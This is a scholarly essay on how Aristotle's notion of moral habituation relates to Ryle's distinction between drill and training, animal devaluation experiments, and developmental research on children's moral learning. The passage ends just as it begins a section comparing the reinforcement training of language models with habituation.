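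Singpurwalla suggests instead that wanting to deserve approval leads learners to think about what deserves it, which largely avoids these problems. A child can want her father's approval before she has any idea of the noble. Once she wants to deserve it, she has a question she can't answer by getting more approval. But she needs reason to answer it, as Singpurwalla accepts, so shame alone can't teach her what deserves approval.

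Shame is also only as good a guide as the community that teaches it. In IV.9 Aristotle distinguishes what is really shameful from what people merely think shameful, and says we should avoid both. An ancient commentator gave eating in the marketplace as an example of something merely thought shameful. A well-brought-up Athenian child might blush at eating there just as she would at cheating, and she couldn't tell from the blush which was worse.

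Sigalet (2011) argues in *Pimps, Pupils, and Philosophers* that under good laws most learners move from being ashamed of what people commonly condemn to being ashamed of what is truly shameful. This is plausible, because good laws would condemn mostly the right things. But to judge for herself whether cheating and eating in the marketplace are truly shameful or only commonly condemned, a child has to think about what is wrong with each. Many children could use reasons in this way long before they were old enough for lectures on ethics.

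### Stories, play and music

Aristotle's plans for young children in the *Politics* rely much less on disgrace. He wants most of their games to imitate what they will later do in earnest, and he wants officials to choose the stories they hear. He also thinks small children need something to occupy them, and he praises Archytas's rattle because it stops them from breaking things around the house.

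Aristotle would also keep indecent talk, pictures and comedies away from the young. He explains this with a story about Theodorus, a tragic actor who never let anyone appear on stage before him, not even a bad actor, because audiences take to what they hear first. Aristotle thinks we respond to people and things in the same way, so everything bad should be unfamiliar to the young.

This is some of the better evidence that Aristotle thinks liking can grow without reasons. Jimenez denies that familiarity could explain the learner's pleasure in virtuous acts, because the learner would then be acting for the wrong reason. Her reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review replies that a child whose parents make her take piano lessons may come to enjoy playing for its own sake, and asks why the same couldn't happen with virtuous acts. It probably could with some, though familiarity would also make the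 customs of a bad household attractive.

Music gives the intelligent reading more support. In *Politics* VIII.5, Aristotle says that virtue involves enjoying, loving and hating correctly, so nothing is more important to learn, and to get used to, than judging correctly and enjoying decent characters and noble actions. He thinks music helps because it affects our characters. The Mixolydian mode, for example, makes listeners mournful, while the Dorian makes them composed. In the next chapter he says that children should learn to sing and play, because it is hard to become a good judge of music without taking part, but that they can give up performing when they are older. The reviewer who thought Jimenez's learners got no further than wanting honour suggests that music alone might teach them to love the noble, and that shame might only discourage bad behaviour.

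Pires de Oliveira (2021), in *Aristotle's Different Approaches to Habituation*, warns against using these chapters to fill the gaps in Book II of the *Ethics*. They describe education in the best possible city, whereas Book II is only about how virtue of character comes about. He thinks that Aristotle is already addressing the concerns of the *Politics* when he discusses upbringing in X.9, and that he doesn't make a good upbringing a requirement for virtue. The warning is fair as applied to the curriculum, since a boy who sees a rude comedy at ten can presumably still become temperate. But Aristotle's remarks about first impressions and music seem to describe people in general, so they are still useful evidence of how he thinks habituation works.

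Aristotle's remark about judging is harder to interpret. The Greek verb, *krinein*, can mean reaching a verdict, but he also uses it for the way the senses tell one thing from another, which animals can do. Moss could therefore accept that music trains a child's judgement without accepting that it trains the child's reason. The remark is harder to reconcile with the view that habituation changes only what a child likes, because Aristotle says that the child gets used to judging and enjoying together.

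## Drill and training in philosophical accounts of habit

Children who learn an instrument, as Aristotle wants them to, spend much of their time repeating things. Some end up able to play only the pieces they have practised, while others become musicians. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) thought results like these come from different kinds of instruction, which he called drill and training.

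### Sloping arms and reading maps

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguishes drill from training, taking his main examples from the army. A recruit learns to slope arms, which means resting his rifle on his shoulder, by repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking. This is drill, or conditioning, and it produces a habit. He can't learn to shoot well or read maps by drill. For that he needs training, which produces an "intelligent capacity". His instructors have to criticise what he does, set him an example and get him to use his own judgement.

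Ryle says that when someone acts from mere habit, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas someone using an intelligent capacity adjusts what she does in light of what happened before. Most adults walk along a pavement from habit, without minding their steps. But a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests her footholds and tries something else if she slips, so she is still learning how to walk there.

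Habits also show themselves in fewer ways than intelligent capacities do. A smoker's habit shows itself in smoking, and Ryle calls such a disposition "single-track". Skills and traits of character can show themselves in countless ways. Jane Austen had to convey the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations, because no single reaction would have captured it.

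So we can rarely tell from one performance which kind of disposition someone has. A soldier who hits the bull's eye may have been lucky. We find out by seeing whether he can get close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and whether he can advise the man next to him. Similarly, a father who sees his daughter hand over her truck on time has seen only one success. He would learn more from what she does when two children want it at once.

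Ryle mainly attacks the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule or reason and then apply it. Considering a reason is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing it well required them to consider a further reason first, they could never start. He describes a boy who picks up chess by watching which moves other players allow. The boy can't state the rules, but he follows them and protests when his opponent breaks one.

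This weakens one argument for the mechanical reading, because a small child who can't say why she shares may still be using judgement. But the chess example doesn't show that she grasps reasons. The player knows which moves are allowed but may not know why anyone would design the game that way, so in Aristotle's terms he could have "the that" without "the why".

### Where Aristotle's word belongs

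In his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle uses the word "habituation" for drill, giving the example of a circus seal that has learned its tricks. He complains in brackets that translators have used the same word for Aristotle's *ethismos*, although Aristotle was describing "how people learn to behave wisely".

He cites no passage to support this. He is clearly right about the result, since Aristotelian generosity could not be a single-track disposition to hand over a fixed sum. The process is harder to classify. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that a thing acquires a habit by being moved many times in a certain way, which could describe the seal. He also thinks some animals live partly by habit. But his remark that people become both good and bad lyre-players by playing the lyre fits training better, because the difference must lie in how they play. *Ethismos* therefore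 seems to cover both drill and training. Ryle's complaint is fair if it means that drill alone couldn't lead to virtue, but not if it means that *ethismos* excludes drill.

Makin argues that a learner's practice can't remain under someone else's control. Virtuous people act on their own decisions, so at some point a learner has to start making her own. A sullen parent who changes nappies exactly as he is told, with no interest in looking after the baby, won't become a better parent by doing it more often. A chess player who moves her pieces only to reproduce openings from a book won't learn to play.

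Makin thinks this creates a puzzle. Aristotle says that decisions come from deliberation, and that we deliberate only about what we can achieve. A new father who knows he will handle bedtime badly therefore can't decide to handle it well, yet he has to make such decisions to improve. Makin's solution is that learners usually don't see how far they fall short. This is plausible for four-year-olds, who tend to think they are doing very well, but less so for adults, who often know they are bad at something and try to do it a little better than last time.

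### Learning to care

In a later essay, "Teaching and Training", Ryle gives drill a more useful role. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, quote his remark that a teacher expects a pupil to use his "inculcated automatisms in higher-level tasks". They also cite his example of a child learning her multiplication tables. She starts by reciting them in order, but she has learned them properly only when she can answer questions out of order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Knowing the tables by heart leaves her free to think about the problem, much as a child who says "thank you" automatically can attend to the person she is thanking.

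But even an intelligent capacity isn't a virtue. Myers (2009), in *Repertoires and abilities*, summarises an argument from Ryle's 1972 essay "Can Virtue Be Taught?" that a surgeon's training would also help him kill his patients if he wanted to. Similarly, a girl who has become very good at judging whose turn it is could use this ability to get extra turns unnoticed.

*Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* (Dougherty, 2020) shows that in the 1940s Ryle treated virtue as a kind of knowing how, like knowing how to swim. By 1958 he thought that knowing right from wrong differs from both information and skill because it includes "an inculcated caring" (quoted in *An Inculcated Caring*, 2022). People can forget their Latin, but it would be ridiculous for someone to say that he had forgotten the difference between right and wrong. If he no longer minds lying, he himself has changed,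 rather than lost a skill or a piece of information.

In the 1972 essay, Ryle asks how anyone learns to care in this way, given that there are no professional coaches in honesty. He answers that we all remember how it happened. Our parents scolded us for some things in quite a different tone from the one they used when we were forgetful or clumsy. He concludes that someone who learns to be honourable ends up *being* a certain kind of person, and that "knowledge" isn't a comfortable word for this. Dougherty finds the essay inconsistent because Ryle also ridicules the idea that only the intellect can take lessons, and seems to imply that the feelings can know things too.

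A parent's tone of voice shows a child what matters to someone she loves. It doesn't fit easily under either drill or training as Ryle defined them in 1949, because it is neither a repeated exercise nor a correction of her technique. It is closer to what Burnyeat and Jimenez say about pleasure and shame than to anything in Ryle's military examples. This suggests that a child could develop excellent judgement and still miss the part of habituation that makes her good.

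Ryle also thinks that nobody can teach caring on purpose, because a parent who displays indignation to improve a child is only pretending to be indignant. That seems too strong, since a father can be really angry that his daughter hit someone and also decide not to hide it from her.

### Routine, and why pianists practise scales

Julia Annas makes a similar contrast in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). Vigani quotes her as saying that virtue "is not a matter of being habituated to routine". In a passage that MacIver (2021) reproduces, she explains that skilled dispositions "are always developing, being sustained or weakened", and she thinks virtue is like a practical skill in this respect. A man who set up a monthly payment to a charity twenty years ago and hasn't thought about it since may no longer be generous, because his giving has become routine.

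Vigani agrees with Annas about routine, but points out that comparing virtue to skill doesn't settle whether habituation is non-cognitive or whether it excludes teaching. People who learn skills also form many habits.

In *Practical Knowledge and Habits of Mind*, Small (2020) criticises how Ryle separates habit from skill. In a passage that Vigani quotes, he argues against the view that drill first gives learners unintelligent habits, which training then either turns into skills or builds on. He replies that even the best musicians and sports players do a great deal of what we would naturally call drill. If drill only produced automatic responses, a concert pianist would have little reason to keep practising scales, because she acquired those responses as a child.

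Ryle has a partial answer to Small's objection. He says that training includes plenty of drill and that skills contain habits, so he would expect pianists to practise scales. But a good pianist listens as she plays them. If her fourth finger is weak, she plays the next scale differently, which makes her practice intelligent by Ryle's own test. Much of what musicians call drill would then count as training. The objection succeeds against the idea that repetition is the opposite of intelligent practice. Intelligent practice depends on the learner noticing things that could change her next attempt.

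This helps the intelligent reading of Aristotle more than the mechanical one, because it removes a reason for thinking that learning by repetition must be mindless. It doesn't show that small children practise as pianists do, since a bored child can play scales while thinking about something else.

Small thinks there can be what he calls intelligent habits. Teachers, for example, hope that their students will think critically, not merely be able to. The idea suits virtue, since Aristotle denies in II.5 that virtue is a capacity, and we wouldn't call a woman generous just because she could give money away if she chose. Other philosophers have also doubted that habit and intelligence are opposites. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, finds Ryle's division between skills and habits problematic and thinks Ryle's attack on intellectualism doesn't depend on it. Miyahara and Robertson,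 in *The pragmatic intelligence of habits*, argue that habits support intelligent behaviour, partly by shaping what people perceive. For example, a teacher who habitually looks for the pupil who hasn't spoken will see things that other teachers miss.

Annas (2021) would resist Ryle's argument about the surgeon. In her reply to Small, Vigani and other critics, she says that a doctor who uses her skill to murder is turning the skill away from its proper end, rather than just putting a neutral tool to a bad use. This may be true of medicine as a profession, but the murderer could have passed every examination, so her skill evidently didn't make her care about that end.

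### Testing for habit in rats

Psychologists often define habit without mentioning intelligence. Wendy Wood, whom Vigani quotes, defines it as a mental association between a cue and a response, which develops as someone repeats an action for a reward. Once the association is strong, the cue can prompt the action even after the reward is gone. Researchers can therefore test for habits by experiment.

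A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, or simply because the lever prompts it to, which they call habitual behaviour. The two look the same, so experimenters use a test called outcome devaluation, in which they make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still presses.

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar, with some earning 100 rewards and others 500. He then gave some of the rats in each group an aversion to the sugar by making them ill after they ate it. Finally, he put all the rats back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything. If pressing had still produced sugar, the rats could have learned afresh that it led to something unpleasant. Without the sugar,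 a rat could hold back only by combining what it knew about the lever with its new dislike of sugar.

Among the rats that had earned 100 rewards, those with the aversion to the reward pressed less than those without it. Among the rats that had earned 500, the aversion made no clear difference, and the rats that had it kept pressing.

These results are a problem for Ryle, who treats conditioning as another name for the kind of drill that produces blind habits. Adams trained his rats only with rewards, and after 100 rewards they still took account of what the lever was for. Training by reward can therefore produce behaviour that responds to changes in what the learner wants, at least for a while. A mechanical reader such as Corcilius, who holds that the learner acts on what she perceives as pleasant or painful, should welcome this.

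Long training does not always produce a habit, either. In *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Behavioral Autonomy During Instrumental Conditioning*, Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained one group of rats to perform two actions, each of which earned a different food. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, whereas rats trained on only one action did not. If anything similar holds for children, a girl who practises fairness with trucks, cakes and swings should be less likely to develop a blind habit than one who only hands over a truck.

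### Testing for habit in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that people become habitual in the way Adams's rats did. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, had volunteers press buttons to earn chocolates or corn chips, and then eat one of the two until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days of training did not.

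De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, two of which tried to repeat the snack experiment. Pool and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans*, also found no overall effect of extra training in a joint study by four laboratories, though there were signs that it made people who were less stressed act more habitually.

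Habits may be easier to detect when people have no time to think. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019), Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the keys. People who had practised for days could follow the new rule if they had enough time, but they often pressed the old key when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. The experiment changed the correct response rather than the value of a reward, so it isn't a devaluation test, but it suggests that an old habit can survive unnoticed in someone who usually acts on her current aims.

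### Spoiling the reward and changing the reason

A rat that stops pressing the lever shows that it can use what it has learned about the lever to get what it wants and avoid what it doesn't. That is enough to pass the test, but it doesn't show that the rat has reasons in Aristotle's sense. If a child passes a similar test, that counts against the view that her training was mindless, though the training could still have been non-rational.

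Failing the test is even harder to interpret. Suppose the girl began sharing her truck because she liked her father's smile. One afternoon she is furious with him and doesn't care whether he smiles, but she still gives the visiting boy his turn. Her sharing looks habitual because it continues when she no longer wants the smile. But she may have come to care about fairness, which is what Burnyeat hopes will happen. The experimenter knows what a rat's lever is for because he built the box, whereas people disagree about what a child's sharing is for.

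The difficulty is greater for virtuous acts. Aristotle says that a just person chooses just acts for their own sake, so there is no separate reward for an experimenter to spoil. A better test would change whether the act is just. Plato describes such a case in Book I of the *Republic*, in which a man borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and asks for them back. Someone with a blind habit of returning what he borrows would hand them over, but a just man would keep them, even though he would have returned them before his friend went mad.

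A case like this also shows how virtue could be both stable and responsive to reasons. Aristotle requires the virtuous person to act from a firm and unchanging state. Rats that had earned 500 rewards were certainly hard to change, but they held to the same response, whereas a just man holds to his concern for justice and has to vary his behaviour to act on it. An experimenter looking for virtue would therefore need to vary both the incentives and the facts. Removing a reward or offering a bribe should not change what the man does, but a new fact about what his friend needs should change it a great deal.

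In III.8 Aristotle says that it takes a braver person to stay calm in a sudden alarm than in a danger he foresaw, because he has no time to calculate and has to rely on his state of character. The experiment with the keys suggests that a quick response may instead come from an old drill. Ryle wouldn't accept that quick responses must be automatic. Bäckström and Gustafsson report that he thought a tennis player's momentary movements could be cunning or stupid, and that she was thinking in making them. To tell a brave response from a drilled one, we would have to see whether it suits the occasion. A soldier who throws himself flat at the sound of a shell has done the right thing, but if he also does it when a child bursts a balloon, his drill probably explains both.

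## Whether children's morality is conditioned or reasoned

Developmental psychologists have their own version of this dispute, which they can test on children. Their experiments can show whether children are able to learn in the way a particular reading describes, but not what Aristotle meant by habituation, since he could have been wrong about how children learn. If three-year-olds turn out to use reasons, the mechanical reading may still be correct, but the theory it attributes to Aristotle will look less plausible.

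### Reward, imitation and stages

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, twentieth-century behaviourists believed that conditioning could explain all our moral tendencies. On their view, a girl shares because sharing has brought her smiles or sweets, and she stops hitting because it has had unpleasant consequences for her.

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, showed that children can also learn without any reward. In 1961 he and two colleagues had 24 nursery-school children watch an adult punch and hammer an inflatable doll. Another 24 watched an adult who played quietly, and 24 saw no adult at all. The children who had watched the attack later copied many of the blows and some of the words. In a study published in 1965, Bandura showed 66 children a film of a similar attack, with different endings for different groups. Those who saw the attacker punished copied him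 less than the others did. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing him what the attacker had done, the difference disappeared.

So the children had all learned the attack, and some had held back because they expected it to end badly. This counts against the claim that such learning is mindless, since they had to watch, remember and anticipate. The learning could still be non-rational and exclude instruction, because nobody had explained anything to the children and they could copy a blow without having a reason for it.

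The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American Lawrence Kohlberg thought children work out morality for themselves by reasoning about their dealings with other people. Piaget believed other children help with this more than adults do, as Macmillan's *Moral Judgment* explains. Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He scored the reasons they gave, not whether they said Heinz should steal it, and arranged the reasons in stages, from avoiding punishment to principles about the value of a human life.

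But both men largely agreed with the mechanical reader about small children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that they thought morality begins as rules that adults impose. Kohlberg held that children between about two and a half and six take "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to bring punishment". If he was right, a four-year-old who hands over her truck has no idea of fairness for her father to build on.

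Kohlberg also attacked schools that tried to instil a list of good traits such as honesty and self-control, an approach he called a "bag of virtues" and traced back to Aristotle. He relied on research from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one situation were often honest in another, and lessons in character seemed to make little difference.

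This is good evidence that children don't become honest just by hearing adults praise honesty. It is weaker evidence against Aristotle, who thought people had to practise. If a habit spreads slowly from one kind of case to the next, we would also expect people like Curzer's Egbert, who learns to be generous only to beggars. Kohlberg objects mainly to mindless or non-rational training, and Sherman could agree with most of that objection.

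### Hitting someone and wearing pyjamas to school

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted that small children treat all rules alike. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked children why acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school were wrong, and whether they would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them or if they happened at a school with no rule against them. By age four, and often earlier, most children said that hitting would still be wrong, usually because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

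Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 American children aged about two and a half to just over four, and again six months and a year later. The children looked at drawings of hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. In the first interview, they said 80% of the time that the act would be wrong even if the teacher didn't see it, and 87% of the time that it would be wrong even if nobody had ever told the child so. A companion paper by Smetana, Rote and colleagues, *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, reports that children in the first interview already distinguished such acts from breaches of convention on every question except how much punishment they deserved. Only the older children made the distinction on that question.

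If a child thought that "wrong" meant "likely to bring punishment", she should think it's fine to hit someone when nobody is looking. These answers therefore count against Kohlberg, and against the claims that early training is mindless or non-cognitive. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it is non-rational. A girl whose parents have scolded her often enough for hitting may find it horrible even when nobody is watching, and say "not OK" for that reason alone.

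Children's conversations with each other are better evidence. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments*, Mammen and her colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds and pairs of five-year-olds decide together whom to punish. When someone had put a yellow toy in the green box, the children mostly cited the rule that yellow toys go in the yellow box. For theft, they mostly just said "He stole", apparently because they expected their partners to know that stealing is wrong. A three-year-old who says this is giving another child a reason and relying on him to accept it. She may have no idea why property matters, but it is hard to say that she can't use reasons.

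Recent results make the distinction between moral rules and conventions look less firm at this age. In a 2026 experiment, *No Fair!*, 70% of four-year-olds said that hitting and similar acts would not be okay even if the teacher allowed them. But 64% said the same about breaking a convention and 68% about dividing things unequally, and the differences were too small to be reliable. Perhaps these children had learned that breaking a rule is "not okay" and gave that answer whatever the experimenter asked.

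*Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) describes two studies at Michigan State University which suggest that four-year-olds often don't see unfairness as a clear moral violation. This matters for the girl with the truck because she is learning to share, while most of the evidence for early moral judgement comes from questions about hitting.

Children may also acquire the distinction over time. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, a study of 93 children in Munich, measured how closely each child's judgements about moral and conventional rules matched. The correlation was 0.78 at two and a half, and only 0.30 a year later. Piaget and Kohlberg were therefore partly right that children begin with a single idea of a rule, though they seem to have been wrong by several years about when children begin to separate moral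 rules from conventional ones.

Even a child who reliably treats hitting differently from wearing pyjamas might do so by feeling. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn most rules from other people, and that they treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it arouses strong emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tested this with a story about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. People tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and those who were easily disgusted were more likely to say so. This would fit Corcilius's view that learners come to find certain acts painful.

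Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants whether the guest's behaviour affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent said that it did. Participants' sensitivity to disgust, measured two weeks beforehand, no longer predicted their answers, but their judgements about harm did. So people seem to respond to what they think the act does to others, which makes the process cognitive. It may still be non-rational, because Royzman's group suspects that people have a built-in prohibition on harming others and don't need to reason their way to one.

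### Telling a child whom she hurt

When a child shoves another, parents often say, "Look, you've made him cry." The American psychologist Martin Hoffman called this induction, meaning discipline that points out how the child's act affected someone else. He contrasted it with power assertion, such as smacking, shouting or taking away toys, and with withdrawing affection.

In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein published a study of more than 400 American seventh-graders, most of them twelve or thirteen. Among the middle-class children, those whose parents often used induction tended to do better on measures such as guilt over wrongdoing and accepting responsibility for it, while those whose parents relied on power tended to do worse. The working-class children showed few such patterns.

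Hoffman's explanation is that a threat makes a child think about what will happen to her, whereas a remark about the boy makes her look at him, and his distress upsets her. This sort of sympathy develops early. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn crying, and most two-year-olds sometimes try to comfort people. Hoffman thought that a parent usually has to apply some pressure or the child won't listen, but that too much makes the child too frightened or angry to take in what the parent says.

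The study can't show that the explanations made the children more considerate, because parents may find it easier to reason with a child who is already considerate. The same problem affects a 1999 study that Smetana and colleagues cite, in which children were better at understanding other people's false beliefs if their parents asked them to think about how a victim felt.

An experiment that Ross Parke published in 1969 avoids this difficulty. He sounded a loud buzzer when boys of about six to eight chose an attractive toy. Some heard it as they reached for the toy and others only after they had picked it up. He then left them alone with the toys. When he gave the boys no explanation, the early buzzer deterred them more, as conditioning theory predicts. When he also told them that the toy might break, they resisted longer, and the timing of the buzzer mattered much less.

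Parke's result bears most directly on the claim that training excludes instruction, because a few words changed how the punishment worked. It is also evidence that training at this age is at least partly rational, since "it might break" is a reason that still applies when the adult has gone. Words may also change how Aristotle's double penalty for drunken offenders works, which also comes late.

For younger children, induction is less clearly an appeal to reason. In Kristjánsson's example, a mother uses induction when she tells her son that he'll hurt his sister, but Kristjánsson thinks the son learns only "the that". Hoffman would add that the remark makes the boy notice his sister. On Cagnoli Fiecconi's account, words can do this by directing the boy's attention, and his desires don't have to follow an argument.

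### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that rewarding children for helping can make them less helpful, the opposite of what should happen if rewards work as the behaviourists thought. Thirty-six German toddlers watched a woman at a desk drop things such as a pen and reach for them in vain. A third of the toddlers earned a toy cube each time they handed something back, and could drop the cube into a machine that jingled. The woman thanked and praised another third and gave the rest no response.

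After a child had helped five times, the woman stopped giving cubes or praise. She kept dropping things, and to help her the children now often had to leave a toy instrument that lit up and played tunes. Children who had received no response helped in 89% of trials and those she had praised helped in 81%, a difference too small to mean much with twelve children in each group. Those who had received cubes helped in only 53%.

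Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers want to help for its own sake, and that material rewards weaken this motive. They suggest that a child rewarded with cubes may come to see helping as merely a means to getting them. That would count against the view that reward trains children non-cognitively, by changing what they want without changing how anything looks to them. But it would not count against the non-rational reading, and they say that the effect doesn't seem to need abstract social reasoning.

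A learning theorist could instead explain the result as a reaction to losing the cubes, similar to one Leo Crespi found in rats in the 1940s. Rats whose food reward suddenly shrank ran towards it more slowly than rats that had always had the small reward. The theorist would then have to say that the toddlers didn't mind losing the praise, which is possible, since they may like jingling machines more than praise.

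*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) reports a similar pattern among 96 children who could give up some of their own things to make an unequal division equal. Children who had earned material rewards for sharing equally were later less willing to do this than children who had received praise or no response. They were not simply retaliating against their partners for ending the rewards. However, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata, 2024) describes a repeat of the helping experiment with four-year-olds in which none of the rewarded children stopped helping altogether, whereas two of the twelve had in the original. The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain.

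If this holds for the girl with the truck, she may share less once her father runs out of sweets than she would have if he had never offered any. His smile seems a safer reward. Vigani quotes Wendy Wood as saying that the rewards that build habits best are "often intrinsic to a behavior", such as the pleasure of seeing one's children enjoy a story. This fits Burnyeat's learner, who is supposed to enjoy the fair act itself. None of these experiments tested punishment, so they provide little evidence about Curzer's account.

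Studies of early helping make it easier to believe Jimenez's claim that children start with some attraction to good acts. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or encouraging them. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) reports that infants help from 14 months, before adults have had much chance to train them. But chimpanzees also help without material rewards, and Aristotle wouldn't say that they love the noble, so this kind of helping doesn't by itself show that children do.

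### Babies and the climber

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to have found something like a moral preference in babies. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

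A much larger study has since failed to find the preference. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024) combined results from 567 infants, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper, about what we would expect from chance. They conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist.

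The original finding would have counted against a non-cognitive account of how moral likes and dislikes begin, because a baby who prefers the helper must have taken in what each character did. It could not have shown that babies use reasons. Since the replication failed, the finding is weak evidence either way, though a failure with one puppet show doesn't prove that babies are indifferent to how people treat each other. The toddlers who left a musical toy to pick up a pen are better evidence of an early concern for others.

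### Quick judgements and where they come from

Even if children can give reasons, the reasons may not be what moves them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually judge first and reason afterwards, as a lawyer looks for arguments once she has a client. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Many people immediately say this was wrong, citing birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, they often still say it was wrong but admit they can't explain why.

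Haidt's argument supports the claim that moral judgement is non-rational, but not the stronger claim that it is non-cognitive, because he counts intuition as a kind of cognition, much as Moss does with appearances. He also thinks that other people's arguments can change our intuitions, so he has no reason to exclude instruction. His interviews show how adults reach a verdict on the spot, not how they came to find such things wrong.

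In his reply, *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that a quick feeling can result from intelligent learning. Our emotions track risks, drawbacks and other people's reactions, and they adjust when things turn out better or worse than expected. An experienced barrister may sense that she is losing the jury and change her approach before she can say what she noticed. The people who condemned the brother and sister may have been sensing a risk in the same way. The fact that nobody came to harm doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that it was worth playing.

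This is a good answer to the view that people respond only to reasons they can state. Whether it makes such learning rational depends on whether responding to a reason can count as grasping it. McDowell would probably say that it can, since he thinks people's reasons may explain what they do even when they haven't deliberated. Moss would say that the barrister's feeling is an appearance, and that appearances don't need reason. On either view, the learning is neither mindless nor non-cognitive. But it is only as good as the experience behind it, since the boy who grew up among bullies also adjusts his feelings to the reactions of the people around him, who cheer.

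### Learning from outcomes and from examples

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from the results of what they do, describes more exactly how feelings might adjust. In its simplest models, a learner keeps a value for each act and moves it part of the way towards the reward she has just received. Suppose that sharing starts at 0 for the girl, that her father's smile is worth 1, and that she closes a fifth of the gap each time. The value rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, even if she has no idea why he smiles. If he stops smiling, it falls again in the same way.

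Other models also learn what each act leads to. A girl who learns like this refrains from pushing the boy because she expects him to cry, so if he asks her to push him on the swing, she can do it at once. A girl who has learned only to assign pushing a low value would need several good experiences first. Adams's rats passed a test of this kind after short training. So even if moral learning is reinforcement learning, it need not be mindless, though it may well be non-rational.

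Adults can learn from outcomes to trust a general way of making moral decisions, as well as particular acts. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025), Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder gave 2,328 people a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. After each choice, people saw what happened. Over 13 dilemmas, they moved towards whichever approach had been producing better results, and many learned to trust the approach in general instead of a particular act. Müller's learner, who comes to trust careful deliberation because acting on it has turned out well, would develop in much the same way. But the people in these experiments could already reason, so the results don't show that a child could acquire reason like this.

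Children also seem to work out rules from examples. Nichols and colleagues have argued that people can do this rationally, by noticing which cases never come up. If a girl hears adults object whenever someone drops litter, but never when someone walks past it, she can reasonably conclude that the rule forbids dropping litter but doesn't require picking it up, even if nobody states the rule. This would be rational learning with very little instruction. Curzer's strict separation of habituation from teaching leaves room for this combination, though he doesn't describe it.

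The evidence that children revise their moral beliefs in this way is mixed. *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* (2026) found that how common a behaviour is affects whether children in middle childhood think it is right, but new information about how common it was didn't consistently change their views. Over longer periods, children do seem to follow the people around them. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a study of more than 400 children aged five to thirteen in five societies, in which cooperation developed differently according to local norms.

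Small children can also be too ready to find a rule. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) had 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds make up a way to play with a toy, then watch a new puppet play with it. Children of both ages enforced the rules they had just invented. Conditioning can't easily explain this, since nobody had rewarded them for playing that way or punished anyone for playing differently. But the finding also means that a three-year-old who protests when her brother takes two turns may know there is a rule without knowing whether it is a good one.

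## What gradient-based training shares with each reading

Reinforcement learning, which gave a simple account of how a father's smile might teach a girl to share, is also a standard way of training AI models. Several philosophers and computer scientists have compared this training to habituation. The strength of the comparison depends on which reading of Aristotle they have in mind and whether they look at the rule that changes the model or at the model itself.

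### How developers train a language model

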